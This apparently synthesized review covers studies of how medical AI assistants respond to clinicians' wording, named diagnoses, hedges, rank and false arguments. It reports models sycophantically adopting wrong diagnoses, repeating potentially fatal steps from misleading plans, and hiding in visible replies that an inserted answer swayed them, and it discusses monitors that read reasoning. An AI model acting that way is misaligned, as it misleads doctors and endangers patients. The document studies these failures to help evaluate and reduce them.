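On multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, the models scored 55–62%. At the root level, they scored 67–90% when the question named the right answer and 28–61% when it named a wrong one. The named answer affected larger models much less. The gap in accuracy between questions naming the right answer and those naming a wrong one was 60 points for the smallest Gemma model, from Google, and 6 points for the largest Llama model, from Meta. But the large Llama model also gained less from a correct suggestion than the smaller Llama model did. This trade-off between resisting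 wrong suggestions and benefiting from correct ones also makes sycophancy hard to train away.

Adding a slanted reason to a question that already named a wrong answer did not make the responses any worse in eight of the nine models. So when a model is given the whole case, naming the wrong diagnosis seems to cause most of the decline in answer quality.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that models cope well with a slanted reason on its own, but this finding is doubtful. They describe the propositional question as neutral, but their printed templates name the correct answer even when the reason points to a wrong one. The question most likely gave the answer away, which would explain why every model scored higher with a misleading reason (67–85%) than on the neutral question.

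No model in the paper answered every yes-or-no version of even one case correctly. But each case had more than 54 versions, and a model that got each version right 99% of the time, independently, would get even 54 versions all right for only 58% of cases. These models averaged 52–61% on single yes-or-no questions, so a score of zero was close to inevitable. An all-or-nothing score like this is useful for comparing models on the same test, but not for comparing tests with different numbers of versions.

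The results pool all three fields, and medicine supplied a fifth of the multiple-choice cases. The researchers limited the models to very short answers, with no room to reason first. Current assistants are larger and usually reason before answering, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

### Typos and tone in patients' messages

The best-known evidence on untidy writing comes from Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*. They took 61 messages attached to invented cancer records and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered them in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, all lower case, exclamation marks, uncertain language and "colorful" (dramatic) language. Four older models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, also classified all the answers by whether they recommended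 managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or other resource.

The researchers reran the original messages to measure how much the advice varied when the message stayed the same. Advice on managing at home changed more often than in these reruns, by 7.0 percentage points with typos, 6.4 with extra spaces, 9.8 with uncertain language and 12.9 with dramatic language. Advice on seeing a clinician was steadier, with increases of 3.1 points for typos and 0.9 for extra spaces. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change but, worryingly, the models wrongly reduced care on the home-management question more often than in the reruns, by 5.9 points with dramatic language and 1.8 with typos.

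Simple text-editing code added the typos and spaces, so there is little doubt about what changed. Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages in uncertain and dramatic language, so those results may partly reflect the rewriting itself. The study had no control in which messages were paraphrased without the change in tone, so it could not separate the two effects.

The researchers also tried seven of the changes on 1,333 cases written in a clinician's style, mostly exam questions, both as written cases and as simulated conversations. They left out the two tone changes because the text was supposed to come from a clinician rather than a patient. Every change lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points, a large drop in the part of the study closest to a doctor's query. The drops were also oddly similar, with the gender swap and the change to lower case each lowering accuracy by 7.7 points in the written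 cases. This suggests a common cause, perhaps sensitivity to any edit, more than a specific problem with typos or capitalization. Again, a paraphrase control would have helped to settle this.

### From patients to clinicians

The findings on typos, spacing and capitals should transfer best to doctors, because a model receives the same characters whoever typed them. But a doctor's typo may well fall in a drug name or a dose, where it can change the facts as well as the form. The findings on dramatic language hardly transfer, since few doctors describe a case that way. Those on the pilot's first-person rewrite hardly transfer either, because a doctor doesn't write as the patient.

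Leading questions from doctors are harder to assess, but technical language gave no protection in these experiments, which suggests that such questions wouldn't be harmless. Doctors usually supply examination findings and test results that patients lack, which should make the model harder to sway. But they may consult an assistant mainly about cases they find difficult, where the model is likely to be unsure too. A doctor's suspicion is also evidence, so a test that counts every move towards her diagnosis as a failure will overstate the problem. Researchers studying clinicians should therefore report right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips separately.

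The patient studies can help a hospital choose which wordings to test, but they are a poor guide to how large the effects will be on its own assistant. To measure those effects, the hospital needs queries from its own clinicians and more cases than it might expect. Suppose 15% of answers flip between two wordings and 12% flip when the same wording is repeated. With 500 cases and one comparison of each kind per case, the margin of error on that three-point difference is about four points, too wide to show that the wording had any effect. With 5,000 cases, it shrinks to about 1.3 points.

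## When the query names a diagnosis or a plan

A doctor often has a list of possible diagnoses and a plan before she consults an assistant, and she may paste in both. For the invented patient, her note might read: "Pneumonia, bronchitis, asthma. Start antibiotics, send home, review in a week." The list leaves out pulmonary embolism, and the plan would delay the scan that could find one. Even if she doesn't ask the model to agree, including the note can change its answer, and Lopez and colleagues measured by how much.

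They used 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. In these records, specialists discuss a difficult real case before the journal reveals the diagnosis. The researchers cut off each record before the discussion and gave the rest to the models in three forms:

- Alone: the case and nothing else.
- With expert input: the case, the diagnoses the specialists considered (including the right one), and the steps that led them to it.
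- With misleading input: the case, the same list without the right diagnosis, and three to six steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

One patient had pernicious anaemia, in which the body can't absorb vitamin B12. The expert input listed it with five other possible diagnoses and suggested a B12 test. The misleading input omitted it, kept the other five, and proposed high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets.

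In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Several can reason for longer or shorter before answering, and counting these settings separately gave 21 variants. Each variant answered every case 20 times in each form. The system prompt instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

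### Measuring content steering

A good model and a good doctor will suspect many of the same conditions, so overlap between their lists doesn't by itself show influence. Content steering is the overlap beyond what the model would have produced alone:

$$\text{steering} = \bar{O}_{\text{after}} - \bar{O}_{\text{alone}}$$

Here $O$ is the number of the clinician's items that appear in one answer, and the bar means an average over repeated answers. If an assistant lists an average of 1.5 of the doctor's three suspected diagnoses without her note and 2.7 with it, the steering is 1.2 diagnoses.

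The models shared at least three diagnoses with the specialists in 65.8% of answers when working alone and in 93.5% after expert input. The share of answers with at least three of the specialists' next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Another model, GPT-5.1, did the matching, but a clinician who checked it found far too few errors to explain shifts this large.

The instruction to work independently didn't prevent steering. Lopez and colleagues distinguish this steering from sycophancy because a doctor can see when a model agrees with her. When an analysis presented as independent includes the diagnoses she suspected, she can't tell which of them the model would have listed if she hadn't mentioned them.

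### Effects on the diagnosis

Expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with increases in all 21 variants. Misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 variants. The table shows how much the models differed.

| Model | Alone | After expert input | After misleading input |
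|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, chat version (2025) | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (August 2025) | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 74.3% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning (2025) | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

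The 5.4-point average falls to 3.5 points without the two oldest models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. More reasoning seems to help. GPT-5 lost 5.5 points with minimal reasoning and 1.7 with high reasoning. The pattern is less consistent in the Claude models, which did slightly worse with a very small reasoning budget than with none.

The newer models may still be easier to mislead than the table suggests. Some of the cases were published before the models' training data ended, and a model that has seen the published answer should be harder to mislead. The paper separates results for cases published before and after each model's cutoff. Across the twelve Claude and Gemini variants, misleading input raised the share of right answers by an average of 0.7 points on the earlier cases and lowered it by 5.8 points on the later ones. The five GPT-5 variants showed a much smaller difference, losing an average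 of 4.2 points on the earlier cases and 5.3 on the later ones. Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly better on earlier cases, but their table marks the difference as significant for all four variants of Sonnet 4.5 after misleading input.

The later cases might just be easier to get wrong, so this doesn't prove that the models had memorized the earlier ones. But a hospital's patients are all new to the model, so the losses on later cases are probably the better guide.

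Because the misleading lists in this experiment were artificial, the researchers ran a smaller test with lists that doctors had written during an earlier trial, in which 28 clinicians worked on up to six unpublished cases. In 25 of the 92 submissions, the doctor had missed the diagnosis. GPT-4o included the right diagnosis in 96.4% of its answers to those cases when it worked alone and in 61.2% after seeing the doctor's list. Nearly all of the drop came from one of the five cases involved, where the rate fell from 90% to 2%. Three of the others showed no drop.

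That is alarming for the one case, but five cases and an old model can't show how often such collapses happen. One possible cause is the length of the list, which the system prompt set at three to seven diagnoses. Each suspected diagnosis copied from the doctor takes a place that another might have had. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### How much of the gain was copying

The expert input contained the answer, so a model could include the right diagnosis by copying the whole list. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate copying from better reasoning.

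Their results suggest that the models copied many of the specialists' diagnoses. In one case, the average answer shared 3.3 more diagnoses with the specialists after expert input. At most one of those could be the right diagnosis, so the models also picked up at least 2.3 of the alternatives on average. After expert input, Llama 3.3 included the right diagnosis in 87.4% of its answers, but when the researchers asked it to choose the most likely condition from its own list, it chose the right one in only 38.1% of all runs.

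The misleading list was identical to the expert list except that it left out the correct answer. If reading the specialists' other diagnoses had helped the models reason, they might still have benefited from the shortened list. Instead, they did slightly worse than they had alone. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers also replaced the good next steps with bad ones.

Some of the gain probably came from reasoning. All 21 variants ranked the right diagnosis *first* more often after expert input, which takes more than copying a list in any order. Even so, a model that includes a diagnosis more often will sometimes put it first by chance. A better test would add a plausible wrong diagnosis to the expert list and measure how often models adopted it, to show how much of the 20.4 points copying could explain.

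For the patient, the 20-point gain when the doctor's list includes the right diagnosis doesn't make up for the 5-point loss when the list omits it. If the diagnosis is already on the list, the assistant adds little by repeating it, although ranking it higher could help. The doctor needs the assistant more when the diagnosis is missing, and steering makes the assistant less likely to supply it. Even then, the better models remained useful, and GPT-5 with high reasoning still named the missing diagnosis in about four out of five answers.

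### Harmful steps in the plan

A doctor can act on a bad plan even if the list of diagnoses above it is good. Clinicians rated the misleading next steps on a World Health Organization scale of potential harm, from none to death. Two clinicians independently rated 114 of the steps and agreed on 78% of them. When they disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe rating. The researchers then removed 13 harmless steps, which left 246.

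The models repeated the most dangerous suggestions less often than the milder ones, but still too often. On average across the variants, they repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps in at least one of 20 answers, 55% of the moderate ones, 41% of the severe ones and 32% of those that could cause death. The shares repeated in more than half of the answers were 22%, 23%, 10% and 5%, respectively.

A doctor usually asks once, and neither set of figures gives the risk from a single answer, but together they put limits on it. The chance that a single answer repeats a step that could cause death averages between about 4% and 19%. For a mildly harmful step, it is between 14% and 40%. These figures include steps the models might have proposed anyway, such as antibiotics for a feverish patient, so not all of the repetition can be attributed to the doctor's phrasing.

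GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 performed worst. Of the 27 steps that could cause death, GPT-4o repeated eight in more than half of its answers, and Llama 3.3 repeated nine that often. The chat version of GPT-5 repeated 11 at least once. Since harmful steps often appear in only a minority of answers, a hospital could filter out many of them by asking the same question several times and keeping only the advice that recurs, though this would also remove some good advice.

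### When the doctor argues

So far the model has seen the doctor's view before giving its own. Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when the doctor challenges the model's answer. They took conversations in which the model's list contained the right diagnosis and asked the model to pick the most likely diagnosis. The doctor then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, or for a wrong but plausible one if it had picked correctly. In one example, the doctor cites five findings from the case to argue that the patient with pernicious anaemia has a different blood disorder.

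In the paper, "corrigibility" is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects, and "resilience" is the share of initially right answers that it keeps. An ideal assistant would score 100% on both. In AI safety, "corrigibility" usually means that a system accepts correction or shutdown by the people in charge of it.

None came close. The last column of the table assumes that the doctor and the model disagree, that one of them is right, and that each is equally likely to be right.

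| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Right after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Qwen3 80B, standard | 93.5% | 25.4% | 59% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 86.4% | 54.3% | 70% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 53% |

Lopez and colleagues call the first three models conformist and the last two dogmatic. Arguing with a conformist model is pointless because it ends up with the doctor's answer whoever was right, and arguing with a dogmatic one is nearly pointless too. The chat version of GPT-5 did best when the model was right in half of disagreements. Once the model is right in more than about 60% of them, the high-reasoning version, which seldom changes its answer, ends up with more correct answers.

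The researchers attribute the GPT-5 results to reasoning, but this is uncertain. The chat version was a separate release, and the reasoning variants barely differed in corrigibility (26.3–27.5%), so the release may matter more than the amount of reasoning. The corrigibility scores also cover different cases for each model. A strong model probably makes its initial mistakes on the hardest cases, where even a correct argument is less convincing.

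In 20 of the 21 variants, the model switched from the right answer to a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than to one that the test results contradicted or that only a novice would suggest. GPT-4o still switched to the novice's diagnosis 78.5% of the time.

Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects in different models. When the doctor only asserted a plausible wrong diagnosis, the chat version of GPT-5 dropped the right one in 16.5% of runs. When the doctor added five supporting reasons, that rose to 45.7%. The rate for the standard Qwen3 rose from 16.5% to 74.6%. But the rate fell from 73.9% to 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.2% to 33.9% for Opus 4.5. With larger reasoning budgets, Opus showed no difference between the two conditions.

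Lopez and colleagues suggest that stated reasons may give the Claude models something to check, while these models treat a bare assertion as an experienced doctor's judgement, but the experiment can't confirm this. A hospital can't expect one rule for its doctors, such as "always explain your reasoning to the assistant", to make every model safer.

### A bare answer or false evidence

In those arguments, the doctor always named a diagnosis, with or without reasons. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested the reasons and the naming separately in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. In one version, the sentence was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In another, it just named that option, as in "The correct answer is D."

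The bare answer led all three models to choose the targeted wrong option more often than the false evidence did. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, chose that option 5.2% of the time with no added sentence, 21.5% with the false evidence and 48.6% with the bare answer. Its accuracy fell from 78.1% with no added sentence to 65.3% with the false evidence and 44.0% with the bare answer. Under the same three conditions, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, chose the wrong option 8.1%, 42.6% and 62.3% of the time, and a small DeepSeek model chose it 12.0%, 62.8% and 73.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 was much better than the other models at rejecting the false evidence, but it still accepted the bare answer about half the time.

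Chance explains little of this. On 444 questions that the DeepSeek model had first answered correctly, it chose the targeted wrong option in 5.2% of reruns without any added sentence, compared with 86.0% of the time after the bare answer.

These results are compatible with the finding that reasons made GPT-5 give way more often, because Lopez and colleagues added reasons to a named diagnosis, whereas Linzmayer and Elhadad compared a named answer with evidence that named none. Both studies fit Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that naming the wrong answer causes most of the harm. A reasonable working assumption is that naming a diagnosis has a large effect on its own, and that adding reasons can increase or reduce that effect depending on the model.

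The figures for the bare answer are still a poor estimate of the effect of a doctor's opinion, which the experiment did not test. "The correct answer is D" reads like an answer key, which a model trained on many exam questions might reasonably follow. The effect also depended heavily on the source given. Attributing the answer to a clinical guideline raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points, compared with 53 points when no source was given and only 4 when "the patient states" the answer.

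A clinician who writes "I think this is pneumonia" probably sways the assistant less than an answer key does. But pasted records often contain flat, unsourced statements such as "Dx: pneumonia", which look more like the version that raised wrong answers by 53 points. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff can copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it reads as established history.

The study also examined whether a reader could tell that the added sentence had influenced the answer. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 73–93% of visible replies did not mention the bare answer, compared with 10–54% for the false evidence. Of the replies that didn't mention the bare answer, 61–88% had adopted it. A doctor who pasted in ten pages of notes may not know the suggestion was there, unlike one who typed it herself.

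The models' written reasoning was more revealing. In the two models that show it, the added sentence was missing from the reasoning at most 19% of the time. To test how a sentence can influence an answer without being mentioned, the researchers took 40 pieces of reasoning in which the DeepSeek model had adopted the wrong option without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each one off at various points, attached the text before the cut to the question without the added sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. If it still reached the wrong option, the reasoning before the cut must already have carried the influence.

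The model typically became more likely than not to reach the wrong option about 35% of the way through its reasoning when given false evidence, and about 72% of the way through when given a bare answer. So false evidence seems to distort the reasoning from early on, while a bare answer seems to take effect near the end. However, the researchers had no comparison with uninfluenced reasoning, and a model may commit late to any answer.

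The researchers then asked a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, to spot the influenced answers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of the influenced ones when it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but no more than 32% when it read any model's visible reply. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. The gap still matters to buyers, because developers of leading commercial models usually withhold the full reasoning.

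A model's stated confidence may not reveal the problem either. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on dental imaging cases and found that naming a wrong diagnosis reduced every model's accuracy. When the prompt said a specialist had endorsed that diagnosis, overall accuracy fell to 35.5%, and the models expressed about as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

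### Giving doctors and models the same cue

Doctors also give too much weight to a striking detail, as the triage notes about heart failure showed. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar compared doctors directly with models by giving both the same short cases, with and without one extra detail. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and muscle pain for five days, and the intended diagnosis is an ordinary respiratory infection. The extra detail is that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which suggests malaria. Participants chose the most likely diagnosis from four options, which always included the one the detail suggested.

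The 47 participants included 20 senior doctors, 17 doctors in training and eight medical students. On 21 cases, they chose the suggested diagnosis 2.0% of the time without the detail and 27.8% with it. The rate for the 22 models rose from 1.4% to 84.9%. GPT-5.5 was the least affected but still chose the suggested diagnosis in 53.6% of cases with the detail, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 57.1%. The researchers ran these models in June 2026. They are the most recent models in any of these experiments, though their makers have since released newer ones.

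The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between clinicians and models. The researchers gave the clinicians 21 of the 100 cases, and those 21 produced unusually large effects in the models. On them, the detail made the three strongest models choose the suggested diagnosis 59 points more often. Across all 100 cases, the increase was 28 points, which implies about 20 points on the 79 cases that no clinician saw. On those 79, the clinicians might have looked less steady relative to the models.

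The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning so that all 22 would run under the same conditions. That may have made the models look worse, since in the case-record experiment more reasoning generally made GPT-5 less susceptible to bad input.

A more basic objection is that the extra detail is a real clinical fact. Returning from Nigeria makes malaria more likely, and a careful doctor would test for it even if she thought another diagnosis was more likely. The study therefore doesn't measure framing, where the facts stay the same. Physicians on the research team decided that the detail never made the suggested diagnosis the most likely one. But only 54.6% of participants chose the intended diagnosis when the detail was present, compared with 86.3% when it was absent, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible.

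Still, every model shifted much further than the clinicians did on the same question with the same options. The standard prompt already told the models to choose the most probable diagnosis, which should have prevented the shift if its only cause were greater caution about malaria.

With a stronger instruction in the system prompt to prioritize common causes and not treat vivid details as decisive, the three strongest models chose the suggested diagnosis 25.6% of the time across all 100 cases, down from 50.7%. Their accuracy on cases with the extra detail rose from 44.7% to 68.5%. When the instruction was instead to avoid missing rare or serious conditions, accuracy fell to 23.5%.

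A hospital should be wary of copying the stronger instruction, though, because it lists travel among the details to play down unless they materially change the probabilities. For the breathless woman who has just spent eleven hours on a plane, travel is one of the main reasons to suspect a clot.

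## Confidence, hedging and professional rank

The doctor in the invented case could write "This is pneumonia", "This might be pneumonia, but I'm not confident", or "The lung specialist says this is pneumonia". All three name the same diagnosis, but in the second she also says how sure she is, and in the third she says whose view it is. Both details can be useful evidence, though they can also mislead the assistant, because doctors are sometimes sure of a wrong diagnosis and specialists make mistakes.

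### Firm and tentative opinions

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, tested tone on MedQA and on harder exam-style cases from the website Medbullets. To steer the model away from the right answer, they added a sentence in which other physicians either had "ruled out" that answer (the firm version) or thought it "might not be" the right one (the hedged version). They also varied whether the physicians were described as novices or experts, and whether the prompt called the model a medical assistant or a medical expert.

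Of the three changes, tone had the largest effect. Models made more mistakes after the firm sentence, and more when it came from experts. Calling the model an expert made it somewhat less easily misled. GPT-4o was the easiest of the eight models to mislead, while the accuracy of three small open-weight models barely changed and sometimes improved. All eight models are now old, and the researchers told them to answer first and explain afterwards, which left little room for reasoning.

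The experiment does not isolate the effect of tone. The added sentence ended by telling the model to "choose the correct answer accordingly", so a model that dropped the option was partly following an instruction. In a hospital, "ruled out" also usually means that somebody did a test, which "might not be" does not imply. The paper's supplement also swaps the labels, listing "ruled out" as the hedged wording. The main text and its illustration agree, so the mistake is probably in the supplement. But if the analysis used the supplement's labels, the hedged wording did more harm than the firm one.

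One of the apparent improvements is also odd. The task is to pick the drug that is *not* a likely cause of a man's nipple discharge, and the right answer is bromocriptine. The prompt includes the statement that expert physicians ruled out bromocriptine. This is meant to be misinformation, but it is true if they ruled the drug out as a cause. LLaMA-3's rather muddled explanation follows that reading, and its answer was correct.

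*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping group, used better wording. Its comments came from a novice or expert physician who said either "I think the answer is probably A" or "I am confident the answer is A". Option A was always a plausible wrong answer. The comments generally made two small medical models less accurate, but this time the physician's stated expertise had a more noticeable effect than the tone. Giving the models more computation, through longer reasoning or a vote among several answers, could restore their accuracy on MedQA but not on the hardest questions. For those, Oh and colleagues advise leaving out other people's opinions, hedged or not.

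Both papers show these results only as charts, and neither tested a current leading model. Firm wording probably makes a wrong opinion more harmful, but these studies don't establish how much more, or whether wording matters more than rank.

### Adding "I am not confident"

Lopez and colleagues tested the effect of a hedge on newer models by rerunning their case-record experiment in three versions. In the first, they put a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning..." before the clinician's diagnoses and plan. In the second, they left the clinician's text unchanged but described the user in the system prompt as an inexperienced clinician, prone to omissions and errors. In the third, they made both changes.

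Without these changes, misleading input cut the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 10.4 points for the chat version of GPT-5, 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash. All three versions eliminated this drop for GPT-5 and Gemini. With the hedge, Sonnet included the right diagnosis in 73.0% of answers, slightly more than it had alone.

When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, all three models kept the large gains they had made without the hedge. This may be because the hedge led them to add their own diagnoses without discarding the clinician's, but the experiment didn't test this.

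The hedge had a weaker effect on ranking. After misleading input, Sonnet put the right diagnosis first in 35.9% of answers without the hedge and 43.0% with it, still a little below its rate when working alone. GPT-5 and Gemini gained little or nothing.

The table shows what happened to the harmful steps in the misleading plans, averaged across the three models.

| Potential harm | Repeated at least once in 20 answers | Repeated in more than half of answers |
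|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% → 20.7% | 23.2% → 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% → 19.0% | 24.2% → 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% → 23.5% | 7.7% → 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% → 23.5% | 3.7% → 2.9% |

The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. With any of the three changes, Sonnet repeated at most 18% of the steps in any harm category. GPT-5 repeated 47.5% of the severe steps at least once without the changes and 39.3–47.5% with them. Of the 27 steps that could cause death, it repeated 11 at least once without the changes and between 10 and 14 with them, so one version made things slightly worse.

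The "at least once" measure is strict, since a step still counts if it falls from ten answers in 20 to one. That probably explains why severe steps seem to persist in the first column but nearly disappear from the second. It doesn't make the result for potentially fatal steps more encouraging. Few of those appeared in more than half of answers to begin with, so the second column can't show much improvement, and the first shows only a small one.

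Lopez and colleagues suggest that hospital software should invite clinicians to flag their doubts and include those doubts in the query. This would help doctors who know they are unsure, but a doctor who is certain of a wrong diagnosis has no doubt to flag and most needs the assistant to disagree. The software could add the hedge to every query, which had no measurable drawback in this experiment, but then the hedge would no longer indicate whether the doctor had real doubts.

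### Job titles

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, varied the rank of the person giving the opinion. They put 308 Medbullets questions to GPT-4o, an old model, and to two models from 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5. They added a sentence saying that a medical student, a resident (a doctor in training), an attending (a fully trained doctor) or a domain specialist had diagnosed the case and selected a particular answer.

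The first three columns of figures show the persuasion rate, which is how often the model switched to the clinician's answer when the two had differed. The last three show how much the model's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the clinician's answer was right.

| Clinician | GPT-4o, persuaded | Qwen, persuaded | Sonnet 5, persuaded | GPT-4o, right advice | Qwen, right advice | Sonnet 5, right advice |
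|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% | −3.2 | +0.6 | −4.2 |
| Resident | 3.2% | 4.4% | 5.4% | −2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| Attending | 5.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | +1.9 | +5.8 | +4.9 |
| Domain specialist | 12.8% | 5.8% | 14.4% | +10.1 | +5.2 | +8.8 |

The persuasion rates are low partly because most of the disagreements involved a wrong clinician. The negative figures are worrying because they mean GPT-4o and Sonnet 5 did worse when a medical student gave them the right answer than when nobody gave them any answer. The drops were only 10 and 13 questions, and the paper doesn't report rerunning the unchanged questions, so chance could account for some of this. But GPT-4o also did worse when other low-status sources gave it the right answer. Right advice from a doctor at a rural community hospital lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, while the same advice from a doctor at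 a leading academic centre raised it by 3.2. Sonnet 5's accuracy hardly differed between the two hospitals.

Some of the other cues that mattered are harder to defend. Doctors from the United States were the most persuasive in all three models. GPT-4o switched to their answers 6.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for doctors from Cameroon. It also followed female doctors more often (7.6%) than male doctors (5.0%).

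Ping and colleagues found a less orderly ranking. In their experiment, the user who made the false claims introduced herself as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson. Varying her role along with other details, such as the evidence she cited, produced 48 versions of each question and 1.2 million trials across the five models.

When the user challenged a correct answer, the odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a physician as for a layperson, 2.19 times as high for a medical student, and only 1.23 times as high for a nurse. When the false claim came in the first query, the figures were 1.83 for a physician, 1.91 for a medical student and 1.18 for a nurse.

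The models gave in to 9.0% of physicians' challenges and 5.1% of laypeople's. The ratio of 2.62 is larger than the ratio between these averages because it measures the effect of role for a given question and model, and averaging over very different questions shrinks that effect. The question mattered far more than the role. The odds of giving in were about 16 times higher for a question one standard deviation more vulnerable than average. The models gave in most often on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk.

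A medical student was nearly as persuasive as a physician in one study and less than half as persuasive as an attending in the other. The experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain this. Zhu and colleagues told the model which diagnosis a third person had chosen, whereas Ping and colleagues had the user contradict the model directly, mostly on general medical facts. Results also varied by model, and two of the five that Ping and colleagues tested gave in to students more often than to physicians. One of the five also judged every answer, including its own, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters.

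Claiming to be a physician can even make a model less likely to abandon a right answer. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the user objected to a right answer from GPT-4o and repeated the same objection for ten turns. GPT-4o changed its answer at some point in 22.7% of cases when the user simply disagreed, 9.7% when he said he was a physician and 8.3% when he said he was a senior physician. Many of these changes didn't last, but after the tenth turn GPT-4o was still right less often when the user had simply disagreed (86.6%) than when he had claimed to be a physician (93.1%) or a senior physician (94.0%).

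The number of physicians who disagreed affected the models' answers more than the physicians' rank did. GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.4% of cases when one physician proposed the wrong answer, and in 22.0% when three physicians agreed on it. When three physicians rejected Sonnet 5's right answer without naming an alternative, it abandoned that answer in 39.8% of cases. Three doctors independently reaching the same diagnosis would be strong evidence, but in a real record, three notes with the same diagnosis may be one doctor's opinion copied twice.

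*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* compared an anonymous suggestion with a specialist's, using 200 cases in Turkish, half of them with images. In one version, the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible wrong diagnosis. In another, an oral radiologist "has stated that this finding is consistent with" the same diagnosis. Accuracy was 58.8% with neither suggestion, 47.8% with the anonymous one and 35.5% with the radiologist's. With the radiologist's suggestion, ChatGPT-5.3 was the least accurate, falling from 57.5% to 28.5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the most accurate, falling from 59.5% to 44.0%.

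Attributing the wrong diagnosis to a specialist made it much more persuasive, but the specialist's rank may not explain the whole effect. "Has stated" is also firmer than "is thought to be", and the sentence with the weaker phrase has no identifiable source. A fairer test of rank would attribute the same statement to a radiologist and a student.

### Whether reasons make a wrong view more persuasive

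Zhu and colleagues found that reasons had a much larger effect than rank. When a user told GPT-4o that its correct answer was wrong and named another, it switched in 1.2% of trials. Adding a professional title raised that to 3.8%. A detailed but false clinical argument without the title raised it to 31.2%, and both together raised it to 38.7%.

The other studies fit this pattern less well. When Lopez and colleagues argued with the models, adding reasons made the chat version of GPT-5 give way more often and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less often. Ping and colleagues found effects in both directions within one experiment. When the false claim came in the first query, models endorsed it in 2.0% of trials without evidence, 2.5% when the user cited an invented article and 3.1% when the user cited invented guidelines. When the claim came as a challenge to an answer the model had already given, the rate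 fell from 8.7% without evidence to 6.6% with the article and 5.7% with the guidelines.

Ping and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering the first query has to assess the medical question and the user's evidence together, whereas a model that has already answered can concentrate on the user's challenge. The written reasoning of two models gives this some support. When the user cited invented sources in a follow-up, 24.1% of the sentences in that reasoning assessed her claim and evidence, compared with 18.2% when she cited them in the first query. But written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, and one model, Qwen2.5, doesn't fit the explanation. Citing an invented article in a follow-up raised the rate at which it gave in from 7.9% to 12.6%.

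The timing of the reasons can't explain why the three studies' results differ, because Zhu and Lopez also gave theirs in a follow-up. The kind of reason probably matters more. A model can notice that a cited article or organisation doesn't exist. But in Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o itself wrote the false arguments around the facts of each case, so a model could reject them only by knowing the medicine. A doctor arguing for a wrong diagnosis would normally also pick out real findings that support it. Lopez and colleagues used this kind of reason too, and the models still responded differently from one another, so the choice of model matters as well.

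Valid arguments also helped models correct themselves. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its wrong answers when the user gave a valid argument, compared with 19.6% when the user only named the right answer. In a separate comparison, it corrected 58.0% of its errors when a medical student gave a valid argument, but only 36.4% when a specialist gave no argument. A junior doctor who worries that an assistant will discount her view should therefore state the findings behind it.

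### Hedges in a finding

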